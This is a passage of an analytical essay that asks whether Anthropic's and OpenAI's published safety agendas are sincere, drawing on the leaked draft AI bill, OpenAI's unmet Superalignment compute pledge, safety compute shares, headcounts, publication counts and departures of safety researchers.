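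Anthropic's reputation for safety could still attract researchers in 2026. Coxon joined that year because of it, worked there for a few months, and then became a prominent critic. The State of AI relays an interview in which he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the work at Anthropic is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters.

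Other former allies have also turned against the company. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees. These are the opinions of a few well-placed people, and only figures for applications, accepted offers and resignations could show whether Anthropic has lost its hiring advantage. A company of that size must in any case recruit many people who never belonged to the safety community.

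Some critics go further and argue that safety-minded recruits help a company build more capable AI, even if they never intend to. Suppose a company needs ten engineers to turn a raw model into a product, and four of them work on making it follow instructions. If the company hires four alignment researchers who want to do this work as safety research, it can move those four engineers to training the next model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback lends the argument some support, since researchers developed it for safety and companies now depend on it to make chatbots useful. Delaney and colleagues add that there is no clear boundary between safety and capability research. A company may also gain indirectly if a respected safety team reassures engineers who would otherwise feel uneasy about building powerful AI.

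The argument depends on what the recruits do. If the same four researchers study deception in small models, they free up no engineers, and they use money and chips that the company could have used for its products. Interpretability falls in between, because understanding a network may or may not help to improve it. So the argument is strongest for safety work that companies have commercial reasons to do anyway, and it cannot show that safety recruits in general speed up the race.

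Recruiting is also the benefit most consistent with a sincere agenda. A company that intends to study scalable oversight has to hire people who can do it, and publishing the work it wants done is the obvious way to find them. Hiring becomes evidence of positioning only if the company uses the agenda to attract people and then assigns them other work or denies them the resources to do what it promised.

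### Lawmakers and the draft bill

A published agenda might also persuade lawmakers that they need not act, or that they should act as the company suggests. Lawmakers have little time and seldom much technical knowledge. If the leading companies can point to research programmes and detailed safety policies, a lawmaker may decide that the industry is already dealing with the problem. A lawmaker who does want a law may base it on what the companies already do, so the companies would not have to change.

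Voluntary promises have not prevented legislation in the American states. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, although every major developer had published something about safety by then. It is more plausible that promises shape legislation. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks of a kind that the leading companies already had. Those companies can no longer quietly drop the practice, but the law requires less change from them than from companies that had not volunteered.

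Anthropic has made influence over policy part of its case for existing. As Hashim (2026) describes the reasoning in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, a company at the frontier gains access to policymakers in Washington and can use it to argue for laws that match the danger. In October 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic's representatives had been showing to members of Congress, giving outsiders an unusual chance to see how the company was using that access.

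Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

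Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, however, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

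To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and the judge would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that nothing in the draft required the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

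Much of the anger was about pre-emption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. The FRONTIER Act would also displace state laws on frontier AI, but Hashim explains that Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it is under existing law for a court to restrict a frontier model. The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later. Hashim thought this indefensible for a company that expects AI to advance so quickly, and feared that passing a weak law would prevent a stronger one. But he thought the draft's parts on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research were better than their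 equivalents in the FRONTIER Act.

At first Anthropic defended the draft. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said the company had been making the same proposals since June in its Advanced AI Framework. Despite its name, that document contains proposals for lawmakers, not a safety framework for Anthropic's own models. A few days later Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see how the proposals would look as a bill. He said Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices and that it did not contain everything the company would like to see in law. Cimino conceded that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough", and, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the company promised to revise it.

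In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz argued that when people circulate a bill, others take them to be asking for what is in it. Negotiators tend to settle near the first offer, so a weak draft from the company with the strongest reputation for safety could lower everyone's expectations.

Amodei gave his own account in December, in a long post answering further criticism from Bullock. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) that Amodei described the text as less than a first draft and took responsibility for the mistakes of presenting it as a complete bill and wording the pre-emption clause too broadly. He also admitted that he had never read it, explaining that it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. This is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress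 should act on these policies, although both could be true if Anthropic wanted the policies but took little care over the wording.

The best evidence for the first premise is that congressional offices asked Anthropic for the draft bill, which shows that the company has access to legislators. It is less clear how much of that access comes from its safety work, since legislators also consult large companies that have no such reputation. The reputation may even have hurt Anthropic once the draft was public. Gold wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) that the company, long seen as the frontier developer that promoted safety, found itself on the defensive. Advocates said they had expected more of Anthropic than they would have of an ordinary lobbyist.

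### Warnings as a bid for favourable regulation

Safety advocates accuse Anthropic of wanting weak laws, but other critics accuse it of frightening governments into passing strict ones. These critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry, or a few firms within it, shapes regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear and blamed it for a wave of state legislation that he thought was hurting start-ups. A month later Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar accusation after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model for espionage. He believed that such reports served to get openly released models regulated out of existence. Meta competed with Anthropic and had built its reputation in AI on releasing such models.

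The economic argument behind the charge is that safety rules might benefit a large company that keeps its models on its own servers, even though they also cost it money, because they would burden some of its competitors more. If a law required every developer to fund a safety evaluation costing $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on the evaluation, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 10 per cent. Some start-ups would give up. A rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would be even harder on companies that release their models openly, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

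Amodei's December post revived the accusation. He disclosed that in 2024 he had personally written several alternative designs for SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, and most of a letter proposing amendments. He had also called the governor about the bill. He believed a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral. The governor vetoed the bill anyway. After SB 53 became law, Anthropic pressed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Amodei thinks the company also played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. The post soon had almost 1.9 million views, 凤凰网 reported. One user asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law, and accused Amodei of seeking control over who may develop AI. Others suspected that he wanted to suppress open models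 that threaten Anthropic's business.

Some features of these laws count against the charge. Amodei has pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so its heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and a few competitors of similar size. That is a reasonable answer to Sacks's worry about start-ups, but it answers LeCun less well because Meta is far above the limit. The leaked draft also fits badly with a plan to keep competitors out, since self-certified evaluators and a high barrier to blocking any model would leave every developer lightly regulated, including Anthropic's rivals. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's explanation that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it worries about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone.

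Anthropic's record can support opposite accusations, depending on which law is considered. Lansing says the company publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53, whereas Amodei describes his work on SB 1047 as an attempt to save it. A critic could reconcile the accusations by supposing that Anthropic wants whatever rules suit it best, strict for others and lenient for itself, but that would fit almost any bill the company supported. To test this hypothesis, the critic would have to name in advance a law that a self-interested Anthropic would never endorse, such as one that burdened the company more than its competitors.

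In the risk factors section of its S-1, where a company must warn investors about what could go wrong, Anthropic states that its views on AI regulation and safety could expose it to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the possible consequences include investigations, selective application of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for staff. Anthropic also lists several open disputes with Washington, including one with the Pentagon, but expects to continue its advocacy. In passages that Lansing quotes, the company adds that the rules it supports would also apply to Anthropic and might slow its growth, and that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors".

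Lawyers write risk factors defensively because shareholders can sue over a danger the company failed to mention. Many of the listed dangers never materialise, but some of the political hostility already had. President Trump had called Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company", and in September he mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel". But the two men also had a private dinner that month and reportedly discussed AI regulation. The company's prominence on safety seems to have brought it both hostility and access to the president.

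The first premise claims only that benefits exist, not that they exceed the costs, so the backlash does not refute it. The backlash does make a purely cynical explanation of Anthropic's lobbying harder to believe, since a company that cared only about its image could have chosen safer opinions. Lansing answers that Anthropic weighed the risk and decided it was worth taking, which a cynic and a believer might both do. The backlash is weaker evidence against a cynical explanation of the published agendas. A president who resents Anthropic's views on regulation has no obvious reason to object to its interpretability research, so a company can publish a research plan, and enjoy whatever goodwill it brings, at much less political risk than by campaigning for a law.

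## Whether compute, staff and publications match the stated priorities

Outsiders can most easily show that a company has fallen short of its safety agenda when it promised a quantity, as OpenAI did in July 2023 when it pledged a fifth of its compute to aligning superintelligence. For agendas that set no budget, such as Anthropic's "Core Views", they have to rely on indirect measures. They can estimate the safety compute share (the fraction of a developer's total or research computing power that goes to safety work), count safety staff, or count safety papers.

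### The compute that OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to research on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI and its critics later disagreed about the wording of this pledge. The company put Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, in charge of the Superalignment team, which it called its "chief basic research bet". Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

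OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left the company in the same week, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received the promised compute.

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who described how OpenAI allocated its chips. The company reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and Superalignment's was always far below a fifth. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity for new projects, which the company called "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Others, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer,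 took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and the company did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

The team still did some of the work in its agenda. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of chips.

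After Leike complained in public, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that put much more weight on testing the models the company was building and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. They may have sincerely changed their minds about what works, but they explained this only after the team had gone.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Research teams at AI companies are usually short of chips, so people from this team might also have exaggerated how few it got. But all of the sources confirmed that the team never got close to the fifth of compute it was promised, and OpenAI did not contradict them when given the chance.

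The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to get it chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. The timing bears on the critic's third premise. If OpenAI was refusing the team chips within weeks of the announcement, it had advertised compute that it was not ready to provide. If the refusals came mainly after November, the plan may have been sincere but lost its main backer in an unrelated dispute. The accounts partly agree, because a shortage that got worse after November must already have existed.

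The *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team got only around 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation. The magazine drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including memos by Sutskever and notes Amodei took while at OpenAI. Amodei had left years before the pledge, so his notes cannot be the source of the figure. Some of the magazine's sources may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be fully independent.

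The shortfall could be worse than it sounds if the team's chips are old. If the figure counts chips, and an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team with 2 per cent of the chips, all old, has only about 0.7 per cent of the computing power.

### How much the pledge required

Whether 1 or 2 per cent broke the pledge depends on how much OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether the pledge meant 20 per cent a year for four years, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

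An example with assumed numbers shows the difference. Let C be the computing capacity of OpenAI's chips in the first year after the pledge, and suppose that capacity triples every year. Tripling is a guess, but a reasonable one. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a survey of who uses the world's AI chips, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Over the four years, the company would have C + 3C + 9C + 27C, or 40C.

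OpenAI's commitment to alignment can be read as 20 per cent of C each year for four years, for a total of 0.8C. It can also be read as a single 20 per cent of C spread over the four years, which is 5 per cent a year and 0.2C in total.

| Year after the pledge | OpenAI's total compute | Share owed on the 20 per cent reading | Share owed on the 5 per cent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | 20% | 5% |
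| Second | 3C | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 9C | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 27C | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four | 40C | 2% | 0.5% |

The ambiguity between the two readings of OpenAI's pledge does not explain a share of 1 or 2 per cent for the team. The team existed only in the first year, when OpenAI owed it 20 per cent on one reading and 5 per cent on the other. The 2 per cent in the bottom row could be used to defend OpenAI, but it is the pledge's share, on the 20 per cent reading, of everything the company computes in four years.

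The gap narrows somewhat if compute grows smoothly instead of jumping once a year. OpenAI would then have had much more than C by the spring of 2024, and the share it owed over the team's ten months would average about 12 per cent on the 20 per cent reading and 3 per cent on the 5 per cent reading. The team would still have fallen short on both readings, receiving at most a sixth of what it was owed on the first and between a third and two-thirds on the second.

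Only the back-loaded version fits the facts. If OpenAI meant to supply 2 per cent of C in each of the first three years and the other 14 per cent in the last, the team received the compute it was due while it existed. By the last year, however, 14 per cent of C would be about 0.5 per cent of the company's compute. This schedule would also be a strange way to pursue a four-year deadline, since most of the experiments would run in the final year. Nobody seems to have told the team about such a plan, and OpenAI disbanded it long before most of the compute would have arrived.

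Most people who read the announcement in 2023 pictured something much bigger than any of these. The Center for AI Safety wrote in *AISN #14*, a newsletter for general readers, that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post wrote of a fifth of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include chips the company had not yet bought. A fifth of all that compute would be 8C, ten times what OpenAI owed on the 20 per cent reading and forty times what it owed on the 5 per cent reading. OpenAI could therefore gain the goodwill due to a very large promise by making a fairly small one. That would be safety-washing in the sense that does not require intent, at least from the time the company could see that people had misunderstood.

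### The answer to the senators

In the summer of 2024, several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of "its computing resources" to safety research, evidently misreading the pledge. OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20 per cent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, and that it continued to uphold it. The reply was a good opportunity to clear up the misreading, but a reader would have to notice the word "had" to realise that the pledge did not cover any chips bought since July 2023.

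One critic called the claim that the compute commitment covered the whole company "gaslighting", because everyone the critic knew of, including people at OpenAI, had thought the compute was for the Superalignment team. After rereading the announcement, the critic conceded part of the point. OpenAI had dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and had written that it expected "many teams to contribute". It never explicitly said that one team would get all of it.

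The announcement supports OpenAI much less on what the compute was for. In 2023 the company said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and disinformation. OpenAI's answer to the senators replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", a term that covers all of those efforts. Under the later wording, compute used to train ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests could count towards the pledge, although OpenAI would have needed it even without a plan for superintelligence. The later wording also has no end date, whereas the original period ends in July 2027.

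OpenAI still has time to meet its pledge, and on the assumed numbers it could provide the whole 0.8C in the fourth year with about 3 per cent of that year's compute. If everything called safety counts, it may have done so already. But this defence fits the wording of the pledge but not its purpose, because an effort to solve a problem within four years needs chips at the beginning. OpenAI set up a team to do the research, denied it the compute it needed and then closed it, which is the clearest shortfall on record among all the agendas from 2023 and 2025.

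### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic has published an estimate of its own safety compute share. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

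This does not break a promise, because "Core Views" did not mention a share. It might still surprise a customer or job applicant who thinks of Anthropic as a safety laboratory that sells a chatbot to pay its bills. Anthropic could answer that it has to build frontier models to study them, as it argued in 2023, so some of the other 94 per cent also supports safety research. Anyone who accepts that answer will find it hard to name a share low enough to count against the company.

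Anthropic also offers a more specific defence, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly measure the company's total effort on safety. This is plausible, because a researcher can spend months studying the inner workings of a model trained on thousands of chips while using very few chips.

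Two other findings weaken that defence. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If Anthropic divides its compute similarly, safety experiments compete mainly with other experiments, and large training runs explain less of the gap. The Superalignment team's experience also shows that some safety research needs a lot of chips. A low share may mean that a company's safety researchers have projects that need little compute, or that they have learned not to propose projects that need more.

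A single week is also a small sample. If a company's safety researchers used 600 units of compute a week and its other researchers used 9,400, safety's share would be 6 per cent. If a large training run doubled the other figure to 18,800 the following week, that share would fall to about 3 per cent, even though the safety researchers still used 600 units. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measurements like this one, and they could find out whether the week in July was typical.

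### Shares of what, and of whose chips

Anthropic's 6 per cent and OpenAI's 20 per cent are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. Anthropic's figure is a share of its research and development compute, while OpenAI's is a share of all the compute it had "secured", which would include chips that answer customers' questions and could include chips it had ordered but not received. The denominator could also be the compute a company owns or the compute it uses. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the compute each developer uses for research and for running its models, and warns that this differs from the compute the developer owns, since some developers mostly rent. SpaceX, which now has its own AI business, rents out some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google, so the same chips might count as owned compute in one company's total and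 as used compute in another's.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an invented example of a full disclosure. The company in the example spends 19 per cent of its compute on serving customers, 4 per cent on safeguard classifiers (programs that screen a model's conversations for misuse), 64 per cent on research that makes models more capable and 4 per cent on other research, mainly safety. Another 7 per cent is idle.

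This company could truthfully report any of four figures for safety's share of its compute. Safety research takes 4 per cent of total compute, or about 6 per cent of research compute, the denominator Anthropic used. If the classifiers count as safety work, the share is 8 per cent of the total, or about 11 per cent of research and classifiers together. To look good, the company would report 11 per cent, while a hostile critic would report 4.

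Larsen and Dean also show the same company after it has slowed down. Capability research falls to 19 per cent, and safety research rises to 11. Safety's share of research compute rises from 6 per cent to about 37, though safety researchers have less than three times as many chips as before. A high share can mean that a company is doing a lot of safety research or that it has cut back on other research. The cutback may be more valuable to people who worry about the race between companies, but it is not progress on a safety research agenda.

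The example allows a very rough comparison of the two companies. If research takes about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, as it does for the invented company, then 6 per cent of research compute is about 4 per cent of the total. On the 20 per cent reading, OpenAI's pledge requires about 0.7 per cent in its fourth year, so Anthropic's share may be more than five times as large. OpenAI's smaller share could still run more experiments, because Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in total compute in 2025.

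### What counts as safety work

Companies could agree on a denominator fairly quickly because the choice is a matter of convention. Deciding what counts as safety work is harder, because some of it, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also makes models more useful. A company that counts all such training as safety could report a large share even if nobody there worked on superintelligence. OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher raises the same difficulty, because a system that can do alignment research at human level could probably also do capability research.

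Larsen and Dean, and others who want to slow AI development by limiting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, need a distinction between capability and safety work that would withstand legal scrutiny. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose one in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. Their definition has to slow progress when a company follows it, still work when a company relabels its projects to evade it, and be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most cases. They point out that a definition covering everything an AI company does would meet all three requirements, but they reject it partly because they want companies to be able to spend their remaining compute on safety.

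They do not think a perfect line exists between safety and capabilities, and they would rather classify a harmless project as capabilities than miss a harmful one. They also ignore activities that use hardly any compute. Both choices suit their aim of slowing development, but anyone using the same categories to test a safety agenda would undercount safety work. Doubtful projects would all count as capabilities, so the measured safety share would be a minimum. It would also leave out work that uses no chips, such as a philosopher's year of writing about how a model should behave.

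A company's own estimate of its safety work is likely to be too high, because it has reasons to count doubtful projects as safety. An outsider who had both that estimate and a figure based on a strict definition would know roughly where the truth lies. If a developer reports 12 per cent and the strict definition gives 10, there is little to dispute. If the strict definition gives 2, the purpose of most of what the developer calls safety work is open to dispute.

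Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report their compute use, with separate entries for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that independent auditors check the reports. Such a system would force companies to agree on shared categories. Until they do, the share of compute used for safety is most useful for tracking one company over time, provided the company keeps its definition the same.

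### Staff and teams

Counting people avoids some of these problems, since safety research that needs few chips still needs researchers. In a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson counted the people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 per cent. Olson (2026) called her result a "rough estimate" and compared investment in safety roles to a "rounding error" beside the money spent on making systems more powerful.

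The four companies differ so much that the average describes none of them. Mentat gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. This would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together, fewer than at OpenAI alone. Either OpenAI has a much larger safety staff than its reputation suggests, or the count includes different kinds of job at different companies. Mentat notes that Olson's column does not define "safety role". The term could cover studying deception in neural networks, attacking a model before release to find its weaknesses, removing abusive accounts and writing policy papers, but only people doing the first are likely to be working on a published research agenda.

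The denominator is just as problematic, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and accountants, whom a growing company hires regardless of its views on safety. If a company has 4,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are researchers, then 200 safety researchers make up 5 per cent of the staff but 20 per cent of the research staff. If it hired another 4,000 salespeople, the first share would halve even though its research stayed the same. This could happen in practice, since Mentat reports that OpenAI was planning to nearly double its workforce in 2026.

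Headcounts may also be becoming a less reliable measure of research effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude was leading about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. When AI agents do much of the work, 50 researchers with plenty of compute may get more done than 200 without it. Even so, a headcount of zero on a promised line of research would show that the developer had not kept its word.

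Outsiders usually hear about staffing when a company closes a team. After closing Superalignment, OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. AGI Readiness advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for very capable AI, and Mission Alignment explained the company's mission to its staff and the public. According to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker*'s reporting, OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams, and when the magazine asked to interview researchers who work on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

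Of these closures, Superalignment's bears most directly on whether OpenAI followed its agenda, because the company had created that team to carry it out. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment dealt with policy and communication, so OpenAI could have closed both without giving up any of the technical research it announced in 2023. The representative's answer is embarrassing, but a press officer's failure to recognise a phrase is poor evidence about the research department's work. OpenAI's 2026 documents also describe alignment tests and internal monitoring, which need staff to run them.

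When a company disbands a team and reassigns its members, they may continue the same research under another manager. OpenAI could argue that this is better because safety researchers have more influence on the people building the models when they sit beside them. But the researchers lose someone whose job is to request chips for them. Kahn's sources thought Superalignment was already in difficulty when it had lost Sutskever but still had Leike. Researchers scattered across other departments would have to persuade managers responsible for products to give them chips. When a team closes, it is therefore worth asking what its former members are working on a year later, which outsiders can partly learn from their publications.

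### Publications

Publications are the easiest of these measures to collect. Lennart Finke examined 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which began in 2023. Finke had a language model estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke used these estimates to classify each publication as safety work or not, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety publications over time.

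OpenAI's share rose, Google DeepMind's rose slightly and Anthropic's fell steadily, though the margins of error overlapped or nearly did. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone who looked only at recent publications might rank it level with OpenAI. If it held up, this result would be important because it would contradict what most people in AI safety believe.

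Readers soon pointed out that the data left out Anthropic's separate website for alignment research, the only place many of its papers appear. Finke agreed to include it in a later version. The omission would lower Anthropic's share, and might account for some of the decline if the company moved more of its safety work to that site over the years. Finke also suggested that the people behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had simply begun to write more. Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of science unrelated to language models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its work than it is.

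One reader objected more fundamentally that publications cannot show whether a developer's work matches its stated priorities. Frontier developers rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, but they have little reason to hide most of their safety research and some reason to publicise it. Suppose a company completes 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects in a year. If it publishes 15 of the safety projects and 5 of the capability projects, safety makes up 75 per cent of its publications but only 20 per cent of its research.

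Secrecy can also create a false trend. If the same company had published 30 of its capability projects a few years earlier, when competition was weaker, its published safety share would have been 33 per cent. An outsider would see the share rise from 33 to 75 per cent and might conclude that the company's priorities had changed, when it had only published less of its capability work. This could partly explain the rise in OpenAI's share. The fall in Anthropic's share is harder to explain this way, because growing secrecy about capabilities should have raised it.

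Finke acknowledged that each item counted equally, whether it was a short announcement or the result of a year's research, and proposed weighting papers by their number of authors. That would improve the measure, but it wouldn't address secrecy or incentives. A company that wanted credit for safety could raise this measure the most easily of the indirect ones, by publishing more of the safety research it already does or by splitting one project into three papers.

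Publications are better evidence about particular topics. An outsider can look for papers on each line of research in an agenda. In 2024, for example, a critic could fairly have cited Delaney and colleagues' finding that there were few papers on deliberately flawed models, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to study. Anthropic has since posted work on its alignment site about a model built with a hidden flaw for auditors to find, ways to catch models that lie, and how a model can pick up traits from seemingly unrelated data. These topics correspond to lines of research in "Core Views". OpenAI's December 2023 paper likewise addressed a question in its agenda, how a strong model generalises from weak supervision. The team wrote it in the months when, by Kahn's account, it was asking for chips and not getting them.

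## What the departures of safety researchers show

Safety researchers at a frontier developer can see what outsiders have to estimate, such as which requests for chips the company refused and which papers it held back. When they resign and explain why, their accounts may be the best available evidence on whether the company followed its agenda. But people leave jobs for many reasons, so critics who treat every resignation as proof of safety-washing will often be wrong. The table lists some of the people who left OpenAI or Anthropic and publicly explained why.

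| Left | Who | Role | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | The company was not ready for the AI it was close to building |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment, OpenAI | Too few resources and a worsening safety culture |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Safety researcher, Anthropic | A world in peril, and pressure to set values aside |
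| August 2026 | Joe Benton | Safety researcher, Anthropic | To check AI companies from outside |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | The race to superintelligence |
| October 2026 | David Robinson | Lead writer of launch safety reports, OpenAI | A broken culture |

Coxon's resignation drew the most attention, although he was not a safety researcher. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a vast amount of text.

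### The reasons people gave

A researcher's reason for leaving bears on whether an agenda was sincere only if it concerns what the company did about the research it had promised. Leike's complaint clearly does. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus*, he said that OpenAI had deprived the Superalignment team of resources, including the compute it had publicly promised, and had become increasingly hostile to safety. Leike co-led the team, which OpenAI had set up to carry out its agenda, so he knew what it received, and Kahn's sources later supported his account. His complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which Goldman (2024) quotes in *Exodus at OpenAI*, is harder to check because a company can give products more attention without taking anything away from research.

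Altman and Brockman replied that weekend that making a new technology safe for the first time is not easy, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They also credited OpenAI with calling for international governance of AGI "before such calls were popular" and with helping to pioneer the assessment of catastrophic risks, according to a forum copy of their note, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. Both claims could be true even if OpenAI refused one team its chips.

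Kokotajlo had left a month before Leike, after about two years at OpenAI. In August 2024 he told Goldman that of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there, only about 16 remained. Those who had left included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, though he could not speak for all of them.

He also described a "chilling effect" on researchers who tried to publish on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is probably the part of his account that best supports a charge of positioning, because those departments have the most reason to care how an agenda looks. A company that wants a reputation for safety might welcome papers on how to make models safe and discourage papers suggesting it is unready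 for what it is building. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about AI risks crucial.

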